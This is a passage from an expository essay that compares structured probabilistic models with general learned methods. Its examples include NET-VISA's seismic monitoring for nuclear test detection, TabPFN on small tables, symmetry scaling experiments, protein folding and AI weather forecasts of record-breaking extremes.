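Arora and colleagues wrote this search specially for the problem, and found it faster and more accurate than simple Markov chain Monte Carlo. The designers of BPL, the program for handwritten characters, also wrote a search specially for their problem. NET-VISA reports only the best explanation it finds, so its users don't see whether other explanations were almost as probable.

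The search keeps up with normal seismic activity on a computer with six processor cores, but it needed 160 cores for the aftershocks of Japan's 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

### Fewer missed events

Arora, Russell and colleagues had already reported in *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference* (2010) that an early version of NET-VISA was clearly more accurate than Global Association. The 2013 paper compared NET-VISA with Global Association on the week of data from March 2009, using the analysts' list as the correct answer. Global Association found 69.7% of the events and NET-VISA found 88.5%, so NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events, without an increase in false ones. Its advantage was greatest where there was least information. Among 36 events with a magnitude between 2 and 3, Global Association found half and NET-VISA found 89%.

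Part of the improvement came from replacing rigid rules with probabilities. Global Association uses a slow wave called Sn only if the station also detected a faster one, Pn, from the same event. In one case near New Zealand, the detector missed the Pn wave. NET-VISA used the Sn wave anyway and placed the event about two degrees from the analysts' location, while Global Association was about eight degrees off. The analysts had located the event after finding the missing Pn wave in the recording and adding it by hand.

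The data centre then ran its own evaluation, in which it counted only events that at least three of its main stations had detected:

| | Three months from June 2012 | 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the analysts' list | 7,898 | 1,078 |
| Found by Global Association | 5,921 | 747 |
| Found by NET-VISA | 6,814 | 862 |
| All events reported by Global Association | 12,458 | 1,208 |
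| All events reported by NET-VISA | 13,575 | 876 |

In the three normal months, NET-VISA missed 1,084 events, 45% fewer than the 1,977 missed by the older program, Global Association. Neither program could have found 340 of these events, because the detector had picked up too few of their waves. Excluding them, NET-VISA missed 55% fewer. It still missed one in seven events, and about half of the events it reported were absent from the analysts' list.

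The Tohoku result is more surprising, because the model assumes that events happen independently, which aftershocks don't. Nearly all the events NET-VISA reported were in the analysts' list, although it missed 216 events on that list.

Treating the analysts' list as the correct answer probably favoured Global Association, because the analysts had started from its output. It also meant that when NET-VISA found real events the analysts had missed, these counted as errors. Arora and colleagues therefore also used the records of regional networks, which have many more stations in their own areas. Of 132 events in the continental United States, the analysts had found 3% and NET-VISA found 14%. In central Asia, NET-VISA used waves at three stations to detect a small event that the analysts had missed, and a regional network confirmed it.

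Analysts later returned to three days of data they had already reviewed, checked 116 additional candidate events from NET-VISA, and accepted 42 as real. A separate comparison used events from 2013 whose positions seismologists knew to within 5 km. NET-VISA found more of these events than either Global Association or the analysts did, but the analysts found eight that both programs missed.

Deep earthquakes are a known weakness of NET-VISA. The 2013 model treats all depths as equally likely everywhere, although earthquakes hundreds of kilometres down occur only in certain regions. It detected 10 of the 15 events between 400 and 500 km deep, while Global Association detected 11. These numbers are too small to prove much, but NET-VISA was also weaker below 300 km in a comparison covering 2018 to 2021.

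### Explosions in unexpected places

The prior for location is more worrying. It makes events near past earthquakes more probable, and a country that wanted to hide a nuclear test might choose somewhere without earthquakes. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), which proposes a successor called SIG-VISA, reports that NET-VISA's inability to detect events in places with no seismic history had hampered its adoption.

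"Inability" is too strong, since the model gives every place on Earth some probability. For a large explosion, the prior on location hardly matters. North Korea's 2013 test had a total score of 821.5 (a natural logarithm), to which this prior contributed −12.7. The contribution of location in that year's data ranged from −4.4 to −23.8, so even the least likely place could have lowered the score by only about 11 more.

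NET-VISA's prior over locations could matter for a weak event. The event near New Zealand had only three detections and scored 16.0. The prior favours the location NET-VISA chose over Global Association's by a factor of about 1,500, or 7.3 on the logarithmic scale. An otherwise identical event in a place as unlikely as Global Association's location would score 8.7, still enough to report. But an event that would score 7 in the likelier place would score below zero in the less likely one, and NET-VISA would discard it.

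This illustrates well what Russell wants from well-founded AI. Critics could identify the assumption that worried them, and the developers could calculate its effect on a particular test and change it without retraining the rest of the model. The remaining choice, how much probability the prior should give to events in unexpected places, is a matter of policy, because increasing it will also give analysts more false events to reject.

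### Sixteen years from prototype to approval

The project began in 2009, and NET-VISA started running alongside Global Association in July 2017. All analysts have used it since January 2018, but only as a supplement. They first correct Global Association's list, then press a button to see the events that only NET-VISA found. In the year to July 2019, NET-VISA's full list contained 86% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association's.

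After analysts began using NET-VISA, they confirmed 4.6% more events, or about seven more a day. This compares different periods, so other changes may have contributed. But the increase shows only part of what NET-VISA can do, because analysts spent most of their time repairing the weaker program's output.

NET-VISA's list is due to become the new starting point for analysts. CTBTO (2026) announced in its annual report for 2025 that a technical committee of member states had approved the change, but the report gives no date for it. The organisation also includes a version of NET-VISA in the software it provides to national data centres, as Keda, Graham and Villagrán describe in *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future*.

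This history shows that the objection's third premise, that a less capable system will not displace a more capable one, leaves out how long a less capable system can stay in use once it is in place. Global Association remained the analysts' starting point for more than seven years after they all had access to a program that missed fewer than half as many events. Still, NET-VISA needed better results to win approval, and there is no evidence that member states would have accepted worse ones in exchange for a model they could understand.

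### Ten years of data instead of three months

The earlier version of NET-VISA relearned its parameters every week from recent data, and experts worried that an error during training could disrupt the data centre's work. The approved version instead uses long-term priors that Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues calculated from about ten years of data, and these can stay fixed for a year or more (*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, 2025).

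They tested both versions on events from 13 May to 8 July, again using the analysts' list as the reference. Overlap, the share of the listed events that NET-VISA found, rose from 0.770 to 0.780. Mismatch, which combines missed and false events but weights missed ones about ten times as heavily, fell from 0.233 to 0.228.

This was a good result for the data centre, because the system became slightly more accurate as well as more stable. But it is less encouraging as evidence about scaling, since the amount of training data rose about fortyfold and the share of events missed fell only from 23% to 22%. This is probably because the model has a limited number of things to learn. Once it has a good estimate of a station's typical error, further examples add little, and it cannot learn from data that detection also depends on direction unless somebody adds direction to the formula. In 2013, Arora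 and colleagues listed this addition as an improvement to make.

However, the experiment wasn't designed to measure scaling. The three months of data were also more recent, which may have partly made up for the smaller amount. A clean test would vary the amount of data while keeping its average age the same.

### Neural networks in seismology

Deep learning has transformed the related task of picking, which means finding when a wave arrives in a single station's recording. In 2018 Weiqiang Zhu and Gregory Beroza of Stanford University introduced PhaseNet, a convolutional network trained on more than 700,000 recordings that analysts in northern California had labelled. PhaseNet was much more accurate than a standard hand-designed method, especially for the slower S waves, which are harder to spot.

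A picker supplies the detections that NET-VISA needs for association, so the two aren't rivals. NET-VISA gets its detections from the data centre's older detector, which compares the signal's recent strength with its longer-term average. Better detections might well recover some of the 340 events that neither program could find. SIG-VISA, still a research project in 2020, would instead extend the probabilistic model to the recordings themselves, so that evidence from other stations could help reveal a faint wave.

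Researchers have built neural networks for association. Zachary Ross and colleagues published PhaseLink in 2019, which takes a sequence of arrivals and predicts which of them share a source. In 2023 Ian McBrearty and Beroza published GENIE, which represents stations and possible sources as a graph. Over 100 days in northern California, it detected about four times as many earthquakes as the official catalogue listed.

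Those results don't show whether a neural network would beat NET-VISA. California has a dense network of stations close to the earthquakes, while the CTBTO has to cover the planet with fewer than 200 stations and interpret waves that have passed through the Earth's core. The evaluations of NET-VISA described above compare it with people and with Global Association, another hand-built system, which it outperformed. None includes a neural network. To get evidence against the bitter lesson, researchers would have to give NET-VISA and a well-trained neural associator the same detections from the global network, then check both against events that regional networks had confirmed.

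The neural systems also use the physics built into NET-VISA. Researchers trained both PhaseLink and GENIE on arrivals simulated from known wave speeds. Such a simulator contains much of a generative model, but researchers run it only forward, to produce examples with correct answers. A network then learns to do the inference from these examples. NET-VISA's model could likewise produce unlimited training data for a network that might replace its search, or even the whole system.

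### What suits this problem to a structured model

Physics helps the hand-built model most. Standard tables predict when a seismic wave will reach a station on the other side of the world, usually to within a few seconds. A short program can therefore include most of what matters and treat the rest as random error with a distribution that people can measure.

Nuclear tests are also rare. The only known ones from 1999 to 2019 were North Korea's six, and a network can't learn much about explosions from six examples. NET-VISA avoids this problem because it looks for events of every kind, leaving a later step to identify possible explosions, and because waves from explosions and earthquakes travel through the Earth in the same way. A neural associator trained on earthquakes could also benefit from the waves traveling in the same way.

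Analysts confirmed about 43,000 events in 2013 alone, and the data centre's archive goes back about 30 years. Labelled data is scarce only in particular places, such as a station that has seldom recorded some type of wave, or a region where no earthquake has occurred. In these cases a model can use data from other stations or rely on physics. A shortage of data doesn't explain why a structured model has done well on ordinary earthquakes.

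Finally, an accusation that a country has broken the treaty would need an explanation that other governments could check. NET-VISA's score for an event is a product of separate factors, so an analyst can see how much each station contributed. For the event near New Zealand, one station in that country contributed 8.8 on the logarithmic scale and two in Australia contributed 12.6 and 14.8. But people already examine every event before it enters the official bulletin, and governments can obtain the original recordings, so they could also check an event found by a neural network. They could not easily check why the network had failed to report an event, whereas NET-VISA can calculate a score for any event they propose.

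## Prediction from small tables of data

Few people who predict from small datasets have anything like the seismologists' tables of wave speeds. A hospital might have records of 800 patients and want to know which new patients will have to come back, and no textbook formula covers that. Such small tables are common in medicine and business. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, report that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a popular benchmarking website, have fewer than 10,000 rows. Structured models seem to have a secure advantage on small tables, because a neural network that starts from random settings can't learn much from 800 rows.

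For about 20 years, the most accurate tools for these tables were gradient-boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost. These programs build a long series of small flowcharts, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They contain no knowledge of medicine or lending, so structured models were already less accurate than one general method before a second, neural networks, caught up.

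Neural networks did poorly because tables have little in common. A word means much the same thing in every document, but a 7 might be a blood measurement in one table and a number of late payments in another. Pretraining on other tables therefore seemed to offer little.

### TabPFN's artificial tables

Hollmann and colleagues' system, TabPFN, learns from tables that a program makes up. In plain words, the program reads:

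```
choose the number of rows and columns and the difficulty
draw a random diagram of causes and effects, without loops
for each link in the diagram, choose a rule at random
    a small neural network, a decision tree or a sorting into categories
for each row
    feed random numbers into the causes at the top of the diagram
    pass the results down the links, adding noise at each one
pick some points in the diagram as columns, and one as the target
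distort or round some values and leave others out
```

This is a generative model of tables. The researchers drew about 100 million tables from it, hid the target in some rows of each, and trained a transformer to fill in the hidden entries. The training took two weeks on eight graphics cards, and users don't have to repeat it. They give the network a real table, including the rows whose target they want to predict, and it returns a probability for each possible answer in a single pass, without changing its weights. Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

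### Why the training approximates Bayesian prediction

Let φ be one of the random causal models, D the complete rows of a table, x the known entries of a new row, and y its target. An ideal Bayesian forecaster would consider every causal model, weight each one by its probability given the data, and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | x, D) dφ

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for so many causal models. The training gets around it. Let q(y | x, D) be the probability that the network gives to an answer. Training penalises the network by −log q for the answer that turns out to be true. Among all the artificial tables with the same x and D, the true answer is y with frequency p(y | x, D), because the same program produced both the rows and the answers. The average penalty on those tables is therefore

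−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p / q)

where the sums run over the possible answers. The network can't affect the first term on the right. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The lower the network gets its penalty, the closer it comes to the Bayesian answer, although nobody ever tells it which causal model produced a table.

Suppose the program could draw only two causal models, with equal probability. In the first, a treatment cures 90% of patients, and in the second, 50%. A table shows three treated patients, all cured. The probability of this result is 0.729 under the first model and 0.125 under the second, so the first model now has a probability of 85%. The Bayesian prediction that a fourth patient will be cured is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 84%. A network that predicts 90% for such tables has an average penalty of 0.454, and one that predicts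 84% has the lowest possible average, 0.437.

The argument covers only tables that resemble the artificial ones, and it assumes that training gets close to the minimum. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that TabPFN's uncertainty depends on the design of the artificial data. If a hospital's records come from a process that the program would almost never generate, the network can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

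### Accuracy and speed

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. For each table they made ten random splits, with 90% of the rows for learning and 10% for testing, and they gave rival methods up to four hours to tune their settings. They scaled the scores so that the best method on a table gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

| | TabPFN | CatBoost |
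|---|---|---|
| Predicting a category, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Predicting a category, after tuning | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting a number, after tuning | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to learn and predict when the target was a category and 4.8 seconds when it was a number. It outperformed each of these rivals after they had been tuned for four hours. It also matched the accuracy of CatBoost with default settings while using half as many rows.

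The scaling exaggerates the margins, since the method that comes last gets 0 even if it was only slightly worse than the winner. TabPFN is also slow to make predictions. With a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, each prediction took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost. A doctor could wait that long, but the delay might be a problem for a bank that checks every card payment.

The creators' company, Prior Labs, has since raised the size limits quickly. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists them:

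| Version | Released | Rows | Columns | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2, tested above | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1 million | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1 million | 6,000 | 220 million |

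These limits are approximate. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gave a limit of 50,000 rows for that version at release, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a limit of only 200 columns for TabPFN-3.

### Where pretrained table models still lose

The broadest test so far is *Beyond IID* (2026), which compared 11 methods on 142 datasets. Some of its authors work for Prior Labs and some created rival methods. Pretrained models such as TabPFN clearly beat everything else on half of the datasets, matched the best alternative on another 20%, and clearly lost on 42 datasets. Two properties explained most of the losses: having more than 100,000 rows, and requiring predictions about a new group, such as patients at a hospital that isn't in the table.

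According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on this benchmark and six others. Neural networks trained and tuned separately for each table still do better on large tables and on predictions for new groups or later periods, though TabPFN-3.5 matches them on these predictions when the table has at most 100,000 rows.

On medical data, tabular foundation models and older methods score closer together than the headline rankings suggest. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* concludes that established machine learning performs about as well as the newer models. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes table and XGBoost 0.828, a gap smaller than the spread of the results. XGBoost led 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU, two large intensive-care databases.

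None of these losses is evidence for structured models, because the winners were tree programs and ordinary neural networks. But the tests leave out two cases in which a structured model might do well. *Beyond IID* excludes tables with fewer than 100 training rows, and none of the comparisons includes a model that an expert wrote for a particular table, such as a pharmacologist's model of how the body clears a drug. TabPFN receives columns of numbers without any such model. Hollmann and colleagues advise users to keep applying their knowledge of the subject, for instance by combining or removing columns.

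### Readable models of tables and time series

Some researchers have tried to keep models readable without having an expert write one for each dataset. *CrossCat* (2015) learns a model of a whole table by dividing the columns into blocks that vary together, then sorting the rows into categories separately for each block. For example, patients might fall into three categories by blood pressure and weight, and into five different ones by income and postcode. People can look at each category and see what its members have in common. *GenSQL* (2024) lets users query models of this general kind, for example to find anomalous rows or the probability of one value given some others.

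Models of this type can handle more rows than TabPFN. Loula Guimarães de Campos's MIT thesis, *Scaling Bayesian inference for generative models via probabilistic programming* (2025), describes Bayesian models of tables that scale to hundreds of millions of rows on graphics processors and give stable answers about small subpopulations. *Learning Generative Population Models from Multiple Clinical Datasets via Probabilistic Programming* (Loula, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reported that learned probabilistic programs produced better artificial patient records than neural networks did. Producing artificial records is a different task from predicting one column, and no test of these models against TabPFN on the same tables appears to be public.

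Better comparisons are available for time series. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) presents AutoGP, which describes a series with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the values at any two times are related. AutoGP builds kernels from parts such as a linear trend and a repeating cycle, which it can add, multiply or switch between at some date. "Linear + periodic" means steady growth with the same seasonal swing every year, and "linear × periodic" means the swings grow too.

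AutoGP keeps a collection of candidate formulas, each with a weight. As it takes in more of the series, it gives more weight to the formulas that predicted the new data well, drops poor ones, and tries random changes to the rest. A user can then ask how probable it is that the series contains a cycle.

On 1,428 monthly economic series, AutoGP had the lowest average error of the methods tested when forecasting up to 18 months ahead. Its forecasts were more than 14% more accurate, and its 95% ranges were more than 6% better. It took 35 seconds per series, compared with 13 for AutoARIMA, a standard statistical method, and 415 for a transformer. The neural networks in this test weren't pretrained, so the comparison has the same weakness as AXIOM's with DreamerV3. AutoGP is also much slower on long series, because doubling the length multiplies the computation by eight.

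Readable methods hold up fairly well against pretrained forecasters. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) compared five pretrained models with classical methods on simulated series. Google's TimesFM-3 was the most robust of the five, but AutoARIMA had the best average rank on seasonal series. AutoARIMA and Chronos-2, another pretrained model, each won 10 of their head-to-head comparisons that showed a significant difference. However, simulated series follow fairly simple formulas, which probably suits AutoARIMA. On real electricity demand, *Comparative Analysis of Zero-Shot Capability of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2024) found that a Gaussian process had no clear advantage even over one of the weaker pretrained models. Neither study included AutoGP.

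AutoGP's list of parts may be a limitation. Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026), in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, had language models write kernels as short programs, using rules that guarantee a mathematically valid result. This did better in 11 of 12 paired runs than restricting the same search to combinations of standard kernels, and reduced error by about 8%. The tasks were small regression problems with standard test functions, not economic series. A person then edited one of the kernels by hand and cut its error by another 5.7%, which would be very hard to do by editing a network's weights. But the kernels that GPT-6 Astra wrote without human help were, on average, as good as the edited one.

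### Knowledge in the artificial data

People put a good deal of knowledge into TabPFN. They decided that columns arise from causes and effects, that the links may be smooth or abrupt, and that tables have missing values and useless columns. They later added more. After *Beyond IID* found weaknesses on tables with many columns, many categories or separate groups, Prior Labs included more such tables in the artificial data for TabPFN-3.5. It also doubled the width of the main part of the network, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

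TabPFN has more built in than methods that learn each table from scratch. It does best on small tables, and the other methods catch up as the number of rows grows. Convolution showed the same pattern in vision.

The strong reading of the bitter lesson, that a bigger network and more data are enough, gets little support here, because somebody had to design the source of the data. The weak reading is better supported. Hollmann and colleagues present TabPFN as the next step in a history in which learned components replace hand-made ones, and their examples, from vision, language and games, are much like Sutton's. The network replaced a learning algorithm that people had designed. The human knowledge that remains is about tables in general, so people can write it once for hospitals and lenders alike, and more computation can turn it into as many training examples as the network can use. Sutton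 claims only that built-in knowledge and growing computation tend to work against each other in practice, and TabPFN looks like a case where they worked well together.

A network trained on data generated by a structured model can even outperform that model. In *Stochastic Summaries*, Stanek and Murali (2026) learned short, readable probabilistic programs from 10 to 300 examples of tree-shaped data, then used each program to generate a large training set for a transformer. On average, the transformer fitted the real data better than the program did. Without the program, though, the transformer would have needed many more real examples. Amazon's forecaster Chronos also learned partly from artificial series drawn from Gaussian processes (*Explore the Use of Time Series Foundation Model for Car-Following Behavior Analysis*, 2025).

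### What users can no longer read

Users who switch from XGBoost to TabPFN lose little interpretability, since nobody can follow XGBoost's long series of decision trees either. They lose more if they switch from a simple formula or a model like CrossCat.

TabPFN learned from causal models, but its predictions don't show which causes it has inferred. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, so patients who take it die more often. TabPFN can correctly predict a high risk for someone on the drug. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know how the patient would do with and without it, and the prediction doesn't include that comparison. Researchers have trained related networks to estimate the effects of treatments, but a doctor can't check the assumptions built into those networks about who received the drug and why.

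Hollmann and colleagues offer a partial remedy called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the columns. It might attribute 12 points of a patient's risk to age and 5 to blood pressure. This can expose an obvious mistake, such as a prediction that depends on the patient's record number. But SHAP describes only what the prediction depended on, so a column can get a large share because it is a symptom of the real cause.

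Correcting a mistake is also harder with TabPFN than with AutoGP. If a shop stops selling Christmas decorations, an analyst can delete the yearly cycle from an AutoGP formula and keep the trend. TabPFN has no separate part for the cycle, so the analyst would have to change the table, or change the artificial data and retrain the network.

Users can still check the probabilities without understanding the network, by comparing them with the outcomes in rows they held back. In *Foundation or Formula*, ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time contained it 81% of the time for TimesFM-3 and 79% for AutoARIMA. This check works as long as new cases resemble old ones. When a hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient, the old rows can't show whether the predictions still hold. With a readable model, a doctor could at least look for the assumption that is no longer true.

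## Why general methods overtake structured ones, and when they do not

A false assumption built into a model limits its accuracy no matter how much data it receives. This is probably the main reason structured models so often outperform general ones when data is scarce but fall behind once it is plentiful. It also suggests that a structured model could stay ahead if its assumptions are true.

### Two error curves

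Suppose a structured model has a fixed number of quantities to estimate from n examples. A simple formula for its error is

b + a / n

The second term is the error from estimating those quantities imperfectly, and it shrinks quickly with more examples. The constant b is the error from the model's wrong assumptions, and more examples do not reduce it.

A general method's error often follows a power law instead:

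c × n^(−α)

Here c sets the overall level of error and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls. If α is 0.25, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples. That is slow, but there is no floor. (Both formulas leave out noise that no method could predict.)

With a = c = 1, b = 0.05 and α = 0.25, the errors are:

| Examples | Structured model | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.316 |
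| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 160,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 million | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 100 million | 0.050 | 0.010 |

With 100 examples, the structured model has about a fifth of the general method's error. With 10,000, it still has half the general method's error, so a researcher who compared them only at that size would sensibly choose the structured model. But by then the structured model has almost stopped improving, while the general method has cut its error by two thirds. The general method overtakes it at about 160,000 examples. Comparing the methods at two dataset sizes therefore reveals much more about their long-run performance than comparing them at one.

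The crossover is at roughly (c / b)^(1/α) examples, so it depends very strongly on b. If experts find and fix enough wrong assumptions to reduce b from 0.05 to 0.01, the crossover moves from 160,000 examples to 100 million, and if b is zero, there is no crossover. NET-VISA benefits from a small b because the tables of wave speeds it relies on are so accurate. The designers of speech recognisers also kept reducing b for about two decades, but each time somebody had to work out what was wrong with the model.

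### What correct knowledge is worth

People can also build knowledge into a general network, which changes the network's curve and may lower c. When α is 0.25, halving c cuts the data needed for a given result by a factor of 16, and this factor is the same at every scale. KataGo's Go-specific inputs may have this effect. The reduction is valuable when data is scarce, but anyone who can get 16 times as much data can reach the same result without the built-in knowledge.

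The other possibility is to raise α. A network with an exponent of 0.25 needs about four times as many examples to match the error that a network with 0.30 reaches with a thousand. It needs about 16 times as many to match the error the other reaches with a million, and about 60 times as many at a billion. Knowledge that raises α would be an exception to the bitter lesson, because it becomes more valuable with scale, and leaving it out would be a mistake in the long run as well as the short run.

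### Three experiments on symmetry

Symmetry is a good test case because it holds exactly. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Designers can build this into a network, for instance by giving it only the distances and angles between atoms, which stay the same when the molecule rotates. The general alternative is data augmentation, where an ordinary network is trained on many rotated copies of each molecule. Three research groups have compared the two approaches at different scales, and their results disagree.

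Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two transformers, one with symmetry built in and one without, to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. At every compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, the symmetric transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one, which would have needed around 13 times as much computation to match it. The two error curves had similar slopes, so symmetry seems to have lowered the constant c and left the exponent unchanged. If anything, the curves converge slightly. If extended, they would meet near 10^27 operations, a hundred times the compute budget of the largest language models of 2024, but the exponents are too uncertain to rely on this estimate.

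In practice, the symmetric network may save less computation than this suggests. Brehmer and colleagues counted operations, but two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the symmetric network used the hardware poorly. Its data advantage also largely disappeared when the ordinary transformer went through a small dataset thousands of times, with the data rotated differently each time. Even the ordinary network had some physics built in. Its designers forced each object to move as a rigid solid, and early trials without this constraint did substantially worse.

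Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a conclusion much less favourable to Sutton. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces. The last column here follows from their exponents for computation:

| Network | Geometry built in | Exponent for data | Exponent for computation | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
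|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.31 | 0.14 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Directions | 0.39 | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed descriptions of direction | 0.75 | 0.40 | 6 times |

These differences are very large, and if they continue at larger scales, the unconstrained network will never catch up. Augmentation kept the unconstrained network from overfitting when data was scarce, but left its exponent for computation at 0.14. The size of the effect is hard to explain. One theory of scaling links the exponent to the number of dimensions in the data, but a molecule of 50 atoms has about 150 coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes only three of them.

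Symmetry may not be the whole explanation. The four networks differ in other ways, and eSEN's exponent improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it finer descriptions of direction, even though the coarser version already had the symmetry. The unconstrained network was also a weak representative of general methods, because it passed messages between neighbouring atoms and got worse with more layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers, whose training had become unstable at larger sizes.

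Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained an ordinary transformer, designed like a language model and with a billion parameters, on the raw coordinates of 4 million molecules. With the same amount of training computation, its accuracy was competitive with that of an eSEN network with 6 million parameters, and it trained and ran faster because current chips and software suit transformers. It also learned rotational symmetry almost perfectly. When the researchers turned a molecule, the predicted forces turned with it, with an average similarity above 0.99 out of 1.

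The transformer also learned how far to attend from each atom, which designers usually specify only approximately. Most networks for molecules ignore any pair of atoms further apart than a fixed distance, often between 6 and 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The transformer's early layers concentrated on about the same range without anyone specifying it, but its later layers attended over longer distances for isolated atoms than for crowded ones. A fixed limit is wrong for some atoms, so unlike rotational symmetry, it contributes to b.

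Kreiman and colleagues compared the two networks at a single budget, so their results don't show which network's error falls faster as the budget grows. Settling the disagreement would require training their transformer and eSEN on the same molecules at several much larger budgets. Built-in symmetry clearly helps at moderate scales, but whether its advantage grows is still an open question. A growing advantage would count against Sutton's advice to leave symmetries out, but it would help Russell little, because eSEN's numbers are no easier to read than a transformer's.

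### Proteins

Designers of protein structure prediction programs have removed built-in geometry in stages as they gained more data and computation. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became the first program to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately. It treated each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, and its final stage gave consistent results however the protein was rotated. Other layers compared positions in groups of three, because the distances between any three points constrain one another.

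AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaced that final stage with a network that works directly on the coordinates of atoms and learns from randomly rotated examples. Brehmer and colleagues report that its designers found no benefit from built-in symmetry. The change also let AlphaFold 3 handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules. These do not consist of amino acids, so AlphaFold 2's way of representing molecules, though accurate for proteins, would have been an obstacle. However, the new design sometimes produces molecules with the wrong handedness or with overlapping atoms.

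AlphaFold 3 kept a version of the layers that work on groups of three. SimpleFold, which Apple researchers published in 2025, dropped those too. It consists of ordinary transformer layers with up to 3 billion parameters, and it came close to the best specialised systems on standard tests.

SimpleFold needed about 9 million protein structures for training, but laboratories had measured only about 170,000 when DeepMind built AlphaFold 2. Nearly all of SimpleFold's examples were predictions by earlier programs, including AlphaFold 2. The geometry built into these programs made accurate predictions possible from few measurements, and those predictions were then used to train a network without built-in geometry. Advocates of structured models can fairly say that the general method would have arrived much later without them, but people who want to predict a structure today can still choose the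 general method.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a harder test for general methods, because the structured model is very good. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a program called HRES, which starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of its motion. Its variables are all quantities people can name, such as the temperature or wind at a particular place. AI forecasting models instead learn from a few decades of past weather. By 2023 several were more accurate than HRES on average.

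Record-breaking weather looked like an exception. The equations of physics apply just as well to a temperature never measured before, whereas a network has no training examples of it. In August 2025, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that HRES still forecast these extremes better. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), covers 162,751 local heat records from 2020, along with tens of thousands of cold and wind records. HRES had smaller errors than three leading AI models on all three kinds of record at almost every forecasting range. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it.

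Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models could not extrapolate properly. But a forecaster can underestimate records in the same way without any such failure. Suppose that temperatures in some place vary around 30°C with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and that a physics program's forecasts are typically off by 2 degrees. An unusually hot forecast is more likely to be too high than too low, so moving each forecast a fifth of the way back towards 30 gives the best accuracy on average. This reduces the typical error from 2.0 degrees to 1.8. On a day that reaches 42, though, the adjusted forecast is on average 2.4 degrees too low, and its typical error is 2.9 degrees, compared with 2.0 for the unadjusted forecast. The underestimate grows with the size of the record. Training an AI model to minimise its squared error teaches it to make this kind of adjustment.

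Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken also ignores false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), by Biegert, Zhang, who led the original study, and colleagues, counted both misses and false alarms for 2022. HRES missed 47% of heat records and an AI model called Aurora missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records HRES predicted didn't happen, compared with 29% for Aurora. Either model can score higher, depending on how the score weighs misses against false alarms. The paper also found that forecasts from HRES and the AI models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusted every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them, and the AI model GraphCast then beat HRES on every variable and type of record tested.

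Comparing forecasts that give probabilities is fairer still, since neither side has to reduce its uncertainty to one number. Forecasters get these probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared the European Centre's physics ensemble with two AI ensembles on the heat of 2022. For records three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities scored 21% and 24% better. Depending on the forecasting range, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction brought the physics ensemble's share down to about the same level, but its probabilities for records remained less accurate than the AI ensembles'.

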